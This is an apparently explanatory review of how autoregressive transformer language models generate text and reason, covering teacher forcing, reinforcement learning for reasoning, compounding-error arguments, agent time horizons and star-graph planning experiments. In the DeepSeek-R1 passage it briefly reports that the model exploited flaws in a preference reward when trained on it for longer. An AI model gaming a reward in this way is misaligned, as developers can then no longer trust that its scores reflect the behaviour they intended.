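# Autoregressive transformers and reasoning: limits of next-token prediction, returns from scale, and alternatives

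## How a language model writes and reasons one token at a time

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. As far as outsiders can tell, nearly all the leading models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 for machine translation. Researchers call these models autoregressive because each token they write depends on all the earlier ones. Their training began with predicting the next token in existing text.

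Critics, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, argue that a program that commits to one token at a time is badly suited to planning and will drift into error. A separate criticism is that making the models larger now improves them little. Both criticisms depend on details of how the models work.

### From a text to a probability for every token

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces how a model processes the phrase "So long and thanks for". A program first splits the phrase into tokens. Common English words are mostly single tokens, but other languages need more tokens per word. A German title of 12 words, for example, becomes 27 tokens. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the network replaces that number with an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand values that represents the token. A second list encodes the token's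 position. Without it, the network would treat the phrase as an unordered collection of words.

The next step is attention, in which each position gathers information from other positions. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the exact procedure. At the last position, "for", the network computes a query vector from that token's embedding, and it computes a key vector and a value vector from every token in the phrase, including "for". It multiplies the query with each key, scales the results, and converts them into weights that add up to one. The output at "for" is the weighted average of the values, so a large weight on "thanks" means that most of the output comes from "thanks". The network runs many of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned numbers. Researchers have found, for example, heads that link a direct object to its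 verb.

A mask blocks attention to later positions. At "thanks", the network can use "So long and thanks" but not the next word, "for". One run of the network therefore yields a valid prediction at every position in the phrase, so training takes far less computation.

After attention, a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. These two steps make up a layer, and the text goes through a fixed number of layers. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With a toy vocabulary of four words, Jurafsky and Martin give "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5, which become probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. One run from input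 to output is called a forward pass.

A separate rule then picks the token. Always taking the most likely one (greedy decoding) produces dull, repetitive text, so most systems draw a token at random according to the probabilities, often after dividing the scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from .44 to .59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to .95. If the draw gives "all", the program appends it and runs the network on the longer phrase, where "the" now has a probability of .77. The loop repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. It never deletes a token, although later text can explicitly correct earlier text.

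### What the chain rule does and does not settle

Multiplying .44 by .77 gives .34, the probability that the model continues the phrase with "all the". The same multiplication works for a text of any length:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for every distribution over texts. Even if writers invent the endings of detective stories first and work backwards, the finished stories still have a definite probability of opening with a given word, then of continuing with another. A predictor with exactly those probabilities would produce the same stories equally often. Factorising from left to right therefore does not by itself rule out any kind of text, including planned text. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this argument the most tempting defence of next-token prediction,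 and they also describe its limit. The right probability for an opening word may depend on having worked out the ending. The chain rule guarantees that this probability exists, but not that a network can compute it in one forward pass or will learn to do so in training.

Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) write in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* that the chain rule "can break down" because the most likely next token may not begin the most likely whole text. The observation is correct, but it applies to greedy decoding, not the chain rule. Suppose the most likely word after "all" had a probability of .5 and the most likely word after "the" had .9. The chain rule would give the correct probability for each pair, but greedy decoding would choose "all", the more likely first word, and produce a pair with a probability of .22 instead of one with .30.

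### Next-token training and teacher forcing

An untrained network has random parameters (the adjustable numbers in its layers) and makes worthless predictions. In pretraining, developers run it over very large amounts of text and compare its predictions with what really came next. The penalty at each position, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true next token, and training lowers the average:

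loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

If the next word after "So long and thanks for" is "all", the loss for that word is −ln .44, or about 0.82. If it is "that" instead, the loss is about 2.5. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the word that comes next. The network also learns a good deal of knowledge this way, because it can only do well on "The square root of 4 is" by giving "2" a high probability.

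Suppose that after "So long and" the network puts most of its probability on "farewell", but the true next word is "thanks". Training penalises the guess, and the context for the next prediction contains "thanks" instead of "farewell". This is called teacher forcing, and together with the mask it lets developers train on every position of a text in a single pass. But when the finished model writes, its context fills up with its own tokens, including its mistakes, and it never saw such contexts in pretraining. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) discusses this mismatch, which is usually called exposure bias.

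### From a predictor to a reasoning model

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the training that follows pretraining, says "A base model does not answer you." When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers therefore continue with instruction tuning, which applies next-token training to example answers to instructions, and with preference alignment, which raises the probability of responses that people or other models ranked higher. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results usually comes last, and it turns the model into a reasoning model.

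A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out as ordinary tokens before its answer. Researchers first got models to do this by prompting them with either worked examples or a line like "Let's think step by step". Every token the model writes is added to its context, so a result it has written down is available to all later forward passes.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes in unusual detail how training builds on this. The team took a pretrained model, skipped instruction tuning, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. A program then checked whether the final answer matched the known one or the code passed its tests, and whether the reasoning stood between the required markers. No rule concerned the content of the reasoning. Each response received a score relative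 to its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Apart from the format reward, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 responses are right, each correct response gets a normalized score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in correct responses more probable and those in wrong responses less probable, within limits that keep each step small. When all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs a starting model that sometimes answers correctly.

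Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model wrote steadily longer responses without being told to, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased as it began rechecking its steps. Part of the gain came from allowing longer responses. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when the team doubled the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

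The model from this experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the released version, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples, a reward for keeping to one language (which slightly reduced accuracy), and further rounds of tuning. It used the preference reward only in the last 400 steps of the final stage, because the model tended to exploit flaws in that reward when trained with it for longer.

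This kind of reinforcement learning differs from pretraining in two ways relevant to the criticisms. The model learns from responses it wrote itself, so there is no teacher forcing, and the reward depends on the outcome of the whole response rather than on how closely it matches an existing text. The architecture does not change, and the model still writes one token at a time from left to right.

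A reasoning model also takes more computation to run, because every extra token requires another forward pass. A chain of 10,000 tokens means 10,000 passes before the answer appears. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines inference-time scaling as improving performance through more computation during generation, and names two ways to do it, generating longer reasoning chains and sampling several responses to the same question. Sampling several responses requires a way to choose among them, such as a vote or a checker.

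A language model also uses tools by generating tokens. Jurafsky and Martin describe an agent as a language model with some actions added to what it can write. When the model generates a search command, an outside program runs the search and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. The model still has to learn tool use in training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that, after the same preparatory training, a model with reasoning training but no tool-use data did substantially worse than a rival on most agent benchmarks. Adding tool-use data to pretraining closed much of the gap, and later reinforcement learning was more stable and reached a higher level.

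### Five things that "the architecture" can mean

Critics who say that the architecture cannot plan, or cannot be trusted with facts, may be referring to any of five things. Developers can change each one while keeping most of the others.

The network is the transformer, with its attention and its fixed stack of layers. Arguments about how much computation fits into one forward pass concern the network, as do complaints that the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. Other networks can generate text in the same loop. Bachmann and Nagarajan ran their planning test on Mamba, which uses a compressed running memory instead of attention, and Mamba failed just as the transformer did.

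The best-known argument against generating text in order, one token at a time, is that small errors compound. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 200 tokens will probably contain a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this argument assumes a predictor that is nearly right at every step. If so, a program that checks the output and backtracks might still extract a good plan from the same network.

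One criticism of next-token prediction concerns the training objective. Under teacher forcing, the network is given the first part of the correct answer while it learns to predict the rest. On some tasks, it can then learn a shortcut that fits the later tokens easily without learning the hard early decision. A program that checks the model's output cannot correct this failure, because the predictor itself is wrong. Training the model to predict several future tokens without showing it the answer removed the failure in some settings, which is good evidence that the objective was at fault there. The claim that next-token prediction causes hallucination, the confident and plausible statement of falsehoods, is also largely about what training rewards.

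Evidence that next-token training fails to teach something does not automatically apply to a model that has since gone through reinforcement learning on its own responses. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or mostly makes the base model's existing ones more reliable.

The system around a language model includes search engines, code interpreters, proof checkers and programs that select from many attempts. A model's failure at long multiplication on its own is little evidence of how well it would do with a calculator. Likewise, when a model and a proof checker together settle an open problem, the result is evidence of what they can do in combination.

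It is easy to confuse the training objective with the decoding rule or the network, as a survey by Wyatt and colleagues shows. They attribute greedy decoding, accumulating errors, misaligned supervision and wasted computation to the next-token objective, although greedy decoding is a rule for picking tokens and the quadratic cost of attention is a property of the network. They later cite experiments in which a transformer's internal states already predict tokens two or three places ahead, and make the much narrower and more testable suggestion that the problem may lie in token-by-token output rather than in the transformer.

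### Limits and returns

The dispute involves two questions, whether the design has limits that no amount of scale can remove and whether the returns from scale are falling. Answering one does not settle the other. A transformer of any size might be unable to carry out some computation in a single forward pass, even if more computing power kept improving its programming or translation. Returns might also fall because good training text runs short, even if the design allowed further progress. The evidence about limits comes from proofs and small controlled experiments, while the evidence about returns comes from the record of capabilities over time and from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or computing power. "Scale" can mean more computation for pretraining, for reinforcement learning or for longer reasoning in use, and gains from one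 may stall while gains from another continue.

Leading laboratories publish little that would help outsiders connect such evidence to their current models. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before answering, but it does not describe the network. Claims that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly, are what Raschka, a writer on machine learning, calls "architecture rumors". In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. The average company scored 41 out of 100, down 17 points in a year. Google does describe the design of its open-weight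 Gemma 4 family, and the model page *Gemma 4 31B* presents a left-to-right transformer. Claims about what transformers can or cannot do are best supported when applied to models like these, whose design is published.

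## Do errors accumulate as the text gets longer?

LeCun's best-known argument against language models concerns the length of what they write. He made it in 2023, in slides for a debate at New York University and in a series of tweets that the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. Picture all possible texts as a tree that branches at every token, with only some branches leading to correct answers. Let e be the probability that a generated token leaves the correct part of the tree. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

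P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

| e | Correct at 1,000 tokens | Correct at 10,000 tokens | Length with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004% | practically 0 | 69 tokens |
| 0.001 | 37% | 0.005% | 693 tokens |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 37% | 6,931 tokens |

LeCun accepts that training makes e smaller, but holds that one "simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely" without giving up autoregressive generation. He called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). He still presented the same conclusion in slides from September 2025, and added that nobody can make such models factual or controllable, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

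Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether real systems satisfy its premises. The formula assumes that the error rate e is the same at every token, that errors do not depend on earlier tokens, and that the model cannot recover from a mistake. The first two premises can be relaxed. If the next token after a correct text always has at least some fixed, nonzero probability of being wrong, the chance of an error-free text still shrinks exponentially with length. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether that probability falls toward zero as the text grows, and on whether the model can recover from mistakes.

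### Few risky tokens, and errors that cause errors

Most tokens carry very little risk. After "The capital of France", the word "is" can hardly go wrong, but the name of the city can. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) therefore gives k key tokens one error rate and the other n − k tokens a much lower one:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and we ignore the risk in the rest, the answer has an 82% chance of being correct. With a 1% error rate on every token, the chance would be 0.004%, but only because the total risk is fifty times as large. Spreading the risk of the 20 key tokens evenly over all 1,000, at 0.02% each, again gives 82%. Concentrating the risk in key tokens therefore changes the forecast only if they become rarer as texts get longer. A 10,000-token answer that still has 20 key tokens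 is as reliable as the short one, but with 200 the chance falls to 13%. A long story with a few fixed facts may be closer to the first case, and a long proof, where any line can be wrong, to the second.

Errors also depend on one another. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so earlier mistakes in the answer should not affect it. Yet *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that models got the last digit right more often after correct digits than after wrong ones. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for this kind of dependence. If a step fails with probability q when everything before it is correct, and earlier errors raise the risk by a coefficient c, the failure rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t − 1). With q at 0.1% and c at 0.01, the rate is 0.27% at step 100 and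 14% at step 500. These values are illustrative, and the paper does not fit the formula to data.

LeCun assumes that a single error spoils the text, so it makes no difference to his result whether that error causes others. Errors that cause more errors matter because they make recovery harder. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found a more direct problem for long outputs when it tested models on repetitive tasks. Beyond a threshold of about 10 to 300 items, the chance of a completely correct output fell faster than exponentially, which is worse than LeCun's formula predicts. The inputs were far shorter than the models' context windows, so running out of context was not the cause.

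### Whether a model can recover

LeCun's argument depends mostly on the premise that no error can be undone. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalises the argument and states this premise as the condition that extending two texts never brings them closer together. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) also derives an exponential decline, for chains of reasoning, but it starts from a hypothesised formula in which the chance of a wrong step approaches one as the chain grows. Neither derivation is evidence about models that notice their mistakes.

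If a text has to match a reference word for word, the condition is reasonable, since a language model never deletes a token. A mathematics problem is different, because only the final answer has to be right. The model can write that its third step was wrong and carry on from a corrected one. Suppose that it goes wrong with probability e at each token and, once wrong, gets back on track with probability r. Over a long text, the chance of being on track then settles at

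r / (r + e)

instead of falling to zero. With e = 0.001 and r = 0.01, so that the model needs 100 tokens on average to repair a mistake, the chance is 91% at 10,000 tokens and still 91% at a million. The same e without repair gave 0.005% at 10,000.

Real models do repair mistakes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to recheck its steps, scored 77.9% on AIME 2024. Without any repair, a chain of 10,000 tokens could succeed that often only if no more than about one token in 40,000 were a fatal error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation nonprofit METR, compared failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with those of a later model. The later model adapted to mistakes much better, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had not worked. Since the researchers read only failed attempts, the comparison doesn't show how often either model recovered.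 The paper also found that agents still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback, which is where one would expect a wrong step to go unnoticed.

### A running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn LeCun's formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

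H = ln s / ln p

At a task success rate of s = 0.5, raising per-step accuracy p from 99% to 99.9% increases the length of task a model can finish from 69 steps to 693. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of 0.9 percentage points. Progress can therefore look slow on short tests even when the model can finish much longer tasks.

Their experiment tests execution alone, by removing the need for planning and knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter English words whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, this would have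 taken 69 turns. Larger models kept going for longer, even though the task needed no extra knowledge.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the number of wrong answers rose, and greater model size did not help. They call this self-conditioning, and argue that it happens because a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

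Reasoning models did not show the effect. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were correct. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right result rather than a likely continuation. Or they may work through each turn afresh because the software removes their reasoning from earlier turns. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, but models without thinking also improved when the researchers deleted the earlier turns, which gives some support to the second. Telling models without thinking to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

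The team then put many words into a single turn and measured how many a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, managed no more than six. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, handled over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5, a model from August 2025, 2,176. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to one fatal error in roughly 10,000 steps.

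An ordinary program would do this sum without errors, and real work involves choices that keeping a running total does not. Sinha and colleagues accept that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. But the task's simplicity makes it useful for examining the argument about compounding errors, because failures are hard to blame on poor planning. The limit rose from six steps to more than 2,000 with models that still generate one token at a time.

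### Ord's half-life for AI agents

METR's software tasks are closer to real work. METR times how long skilled people need for each task and records whether an AI agent completes it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it has an estimated 50% chance of success. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple explanation of these results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). An agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon, T₅₀, is then the agent's half-life:

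P(success) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord suggested that this happens because long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. LeCun's argument is the same, except that he measures length in tokens and Ord measures it in the time a human would need.

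A constant failure rate also implies that the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. METR's first estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, while a constant rate predicts 19 minutes at 80%. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise. The mismatch is much larger for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts that model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour, but a constant rate would predict almost four hours at 80%.

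Taken at face value, this means that the agent fails more often on short tasks, and less often on very long ones, than a constant rate allows. But METR does not measure the two horizons separately. For each model it fits a single curve,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^β)

and reads both horizons from it. The 80% horizon is always (1/4)^(1/β) of the 50% horizon, so the ratio contains no information beyond the fitted slope β. That slope is sensitive to a few failures on very easy tasks. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2, which more than doubled the ratio. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. The mismatch is a reason to doubt a single constant rate for all tasks, but its size depends heavily on the choice of curve.

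Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) relies on an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted curves that let the failure rate change over time. For every model, the fitted rate fell as tasks got longer, and it fell faster for humans. Ord concludes that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, and that nobody yet knows how long a task they can complete with 99% reliability.

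That conclusion may also go too far. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any METR curve with a β of 1 or less, meaning an 80% horizon of at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate. Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy, and an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on the hard ones and 10 hours on the easy ones. Its average success rate is 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks. The failure rate appears to drop sharply after the first hour, but only because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at one hour. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

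METR's data look like a mixture of tasks with very different success rates. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed every time on another third. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts at the same task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) find that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed risk of failure per minute.

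METR added far longer tasks in November 2026, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Zhao proved that even a perfectly measured curve of this kind could not show whether the failure rate rises or falls within a task. Repeated attempts at the same task help answer that question, but only if the start of a long task is as hard as a short task on its own. Zhao tested this condition with two open reasoning models on a task whose steps a program can check, asking for a certain number of steps and then twice as many. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the same opening steps when the task was longer. Mistakes in the additional steps cannot explain this, because those steps come later. The largest part of the effect seems to come from the longer lists that the models had to read before they began.

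## What next-token training can fail to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan worry that next-token training can fail to teach a model how to make its first choice, so it has to guess. This concerns them more than errors that build up over a long text. They trained transformers on 200,000 examples of a puzzle with a simple solution, and the models did no better than chance.

### A path through a star graph

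A star graph consists of several separate arms that start at the same central point. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms, whose points have arbitrary numbers as names:

```
4 → 9 → 1 → 3
4 → 8 → 2 → 7
4 → 5 → 10 → 6
```

The model receives the links in this drawing as a list in random order (for example 2 7, 4 5, 9 1, 4 8, 10 6, 1 3, 8 2, 4 9, 5 10), followed by the start, 4, and the goal, 7. It has to write the path from start to goal, 4 8 2 7.

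The only choice is the first step, from 4 to 9, 8 or 5. The easy way to choose is to work backwards from 7. Only 2 leads to 7, and only 8 leads to 2, so the path must begin with 8. But the model has to work this out before it writes 8.

With teacher forcing, the model needs to work backwards only for the first step. When it learns to predict the 2, its input already contains the correct "4 8", so it only has to find the link that begins with 8 and copy the other number. It can predict the 7 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, its loss on the later steps is close to zero and it learns nothing more from them. At the first step it picks one of three arms at random, which gives a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10.

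That one loss is now the only signal that could teach the model to work backwards, and a method that is nearly right does not lower it. A model that traces one link correctly and the next one wrongly ends up at an arbitrary point, so its guess is no better than before. If a solution takes l operations and the model has C candidates for each, it has to search through C^l combinations with no sign that it is getting closer. With 10 candidates and 5 operations, that is 100,000 combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan derive this under simplifying assumptions and do not claim to have proved it for real transformers.

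The experiments used a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs, so the models were not tested on larger graphs or longer paths than those in training. The table gives the percentage of paths that were entirely correct.

| Arms and points per arm | Chance | GPT-2 Large | Mamba | GPT-2 Large, teacherless | GPT-2 Large, reversed |
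|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 points | 50 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, 20 points | 50 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms, 5 points | 20 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms, 5 points | 10 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms, 5 points | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With ordinary training, accuracy stays near 1/d for d arms. On graphs with 20 arms, the models had trouble fitting even the training data. To check that the others had learned the trick, the researchers wrote a random first step into the answer. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models then followed that arm to its end more than 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. When the small transformer was given the correct first step, it almost always got the rest right, even on arms with 40 points, so compounding errors had very little to do with the failure.

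The last two columns show the remedies. Reversed training has the model write the path from the goal back to the centre, so each step has only one possible link. It works very well, but somebody has to know in advance that this order is easier. Diffusion models can fill in a text in other orders, and *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) studies them on variants of this puzzle. Teacherless training replaces the correct answer in the input with dummy tokens, so the model has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large learned the last points of the path first, which suggests that it had found the backward method by itself. The small transformer succeeded with teacherless training only on the smallest graph, and Mamba did not succeed on any.

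Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with stories. Suppose a friend betrays the hero and later turns out to be a double agent. The author had to plan the explanation before writing the betrayal, but a model in training gets the betrayal as input and can predict much of the explanation from it. It might then learn to write arbitrary betrayals and add contrived explanations afterwards. They have not tested this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text.

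### How much depends on the puzzle

Small changes to the puzzle make it learnable. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed the failure on graphs of only nine points, then got models to solve small star graphs while keeping teacher forcing. One method hides or replaces some correct answer tokens during training. Another mixes arms of different lengths, and a third sometimes names a point midway along the arm as the goal.

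The third method leaves the Clever Hans cheat available, so the cheat cannot be the whole explanation. Frydenlund thinks the model needs easier versions of the same problem. If the goal in the example above is 8, the first step is obvious. If the goal is 2, the model has to trace one link back, and if it is 7, two links. The original puzzle always uses the hardest version. Ordinary text probably contains easy and hard versions of most problems, so there is good reason to doubt that the failure carries over to it directly.

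But none of these methods kept working as the graphs grew, and Frydenlund never went beyond 5 arms or 15 points. The results also depend on the training data. Frydenlund generated new graphs throughout training, while Bachmann and Nagarajan used a fixed set. With a fixed set, naming a point midway along the arm worked in only 3 of 20 runs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also describes the fixed set as the harder test and attributes two rival methods' weaker results to it.

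The puzzle may not test planning. In one experiment, Frydenlund had models first write out the two ends of every arm, in a fixed order. The models could name the first point of an arm but not the matching far end, although this required no choice, only following the links. The hard part seems to be following several links in a row without writing them down.

A model can avoid that work if it has memorised the graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the links of a star graph with up to 50,000 points until the models had stored it in their parameters. They also trained the models to give the first step for three quarters of the arms. On the remaining arms, the models chose the first step with up to 100% accuracy, although no example had shown them those arms from end to end. The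 embeddings of points on the same arm had moved close together, so the model could pick the first step nearest to the goal instead of tracing up to ten links. Next-token training had therefore taught the hard first step that it fails to teach when the graph is in the prompt.

### Training on several future tokens

Multi-token prediction changes the training objective more gently than teacherless training does. The model keeps the correct earlier text in its input but gets extra outputs, called heads, which predict the tokens after the next one. With k heads, the loss is

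loss = −(1/T) · Σₜ (1/k) · Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ)

where m runs from 1 to k, and pₘ is the prediction of the head that looks m tokens ahead. With k = 1, this is the ordinary next-token loss. In the star graph above, a model with three heads has to predict 8, 2 and 7 all at once when it has seen only the 4. The trick of following the only link no longer gives it the 2, because the 8 is not in its input yet. After training, the model can drop the extra heads and write one token at a time as usual.

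Gloeckle and colleagues introduced this version in 2024. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that it substantially improves results on mathematics and programming benchmarks, and that DeepSeek-V3 is among the leading models that use multi-token prediction. DeepSeek's variant predicts the extra tokens one after another instead of in parallel.

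On star graphs with two arms of five points, Huang and colleagues found that a single extra prediction head raised accuracy from 50% to 100%, given 500,000 training examples. They then tried binary trees, which branch at every step, so the model can never just follow the only link. Ordinary training now improved with more data, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so it must do more than stop the model from using that shortcut.

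They also trained models on two harder puzzles, Countdown and 3-SAT. Countdown asks for a calculation that reaches a target, such as making 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97. One solution is (97 − 40) / (14 − 11), and the model needs to find the solution before it writes the first number. Accuracy rose only from 60.3% with ordinary training to 64.9% with seven heads. 3-SAT asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions. The score rose from 10.4% to 28.2% with two heads and 87.5% with seven.

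To explain the gains, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer with two layers on a tiny star graph. Take the input 3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3. The first eight numbers are four links, and the last two are the goal, 0, and the start, 3. The model has to find the 6 that lies between them. It can do so in three moves:

1. From the final 3, look one position back to find the goal, 0.
2. Find the other 0, in the list of links.
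3. Look one position back from there to find the 6.

The first layer can learn to look one position back, and the second layer can learn to match the two zeros. With two prediction heads, the second head has to predict the 0, which is always one position back from the end. Its error signal reaches the first layer without passing through the second layer, so the first layer learns to look back, and the second layer then only has to learn the matching. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling.

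Under ordinary training, the first layer gets its signal only through the second layer, which has learned nothing yet and averages over all positions. The correct answer, 6, is somewhere in the list but never one position back from the end. The signal therefore pushes the first layer away from looking back, the behavior it needs to learn. The proof fixes several of the model's parameters in advance, but a standard transformer with eight layers showed a similar attention pattern on graphs with five arms.

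Multi-token prediction does not always work. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models with four heads failed on a star graph with five arms of length five. A model that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved it perfectly.

*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces latent lookahead training, which also lets the model look ahead when it writes. Before choosing a token, the network feeds its output vector back in as the next input, without turning it into a token, and repeats this a set number of times. Training compares each of these vectors with the true token at its future position. The vectors can attend to one another in both directions, so a later one can correct an earlier one. In a Sudoku, for instance, an empty cell might seem to allow either 1 or 3, but if a later cell in the same row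 can only take 3, the first must be 1.

Noci and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from scratch. As a control, they gave some models the same number of extra positions filled with meaningless pause tokens.

| Accuracy (%) | Next-token training | With pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA (paths through a graph) | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
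| Mazes | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

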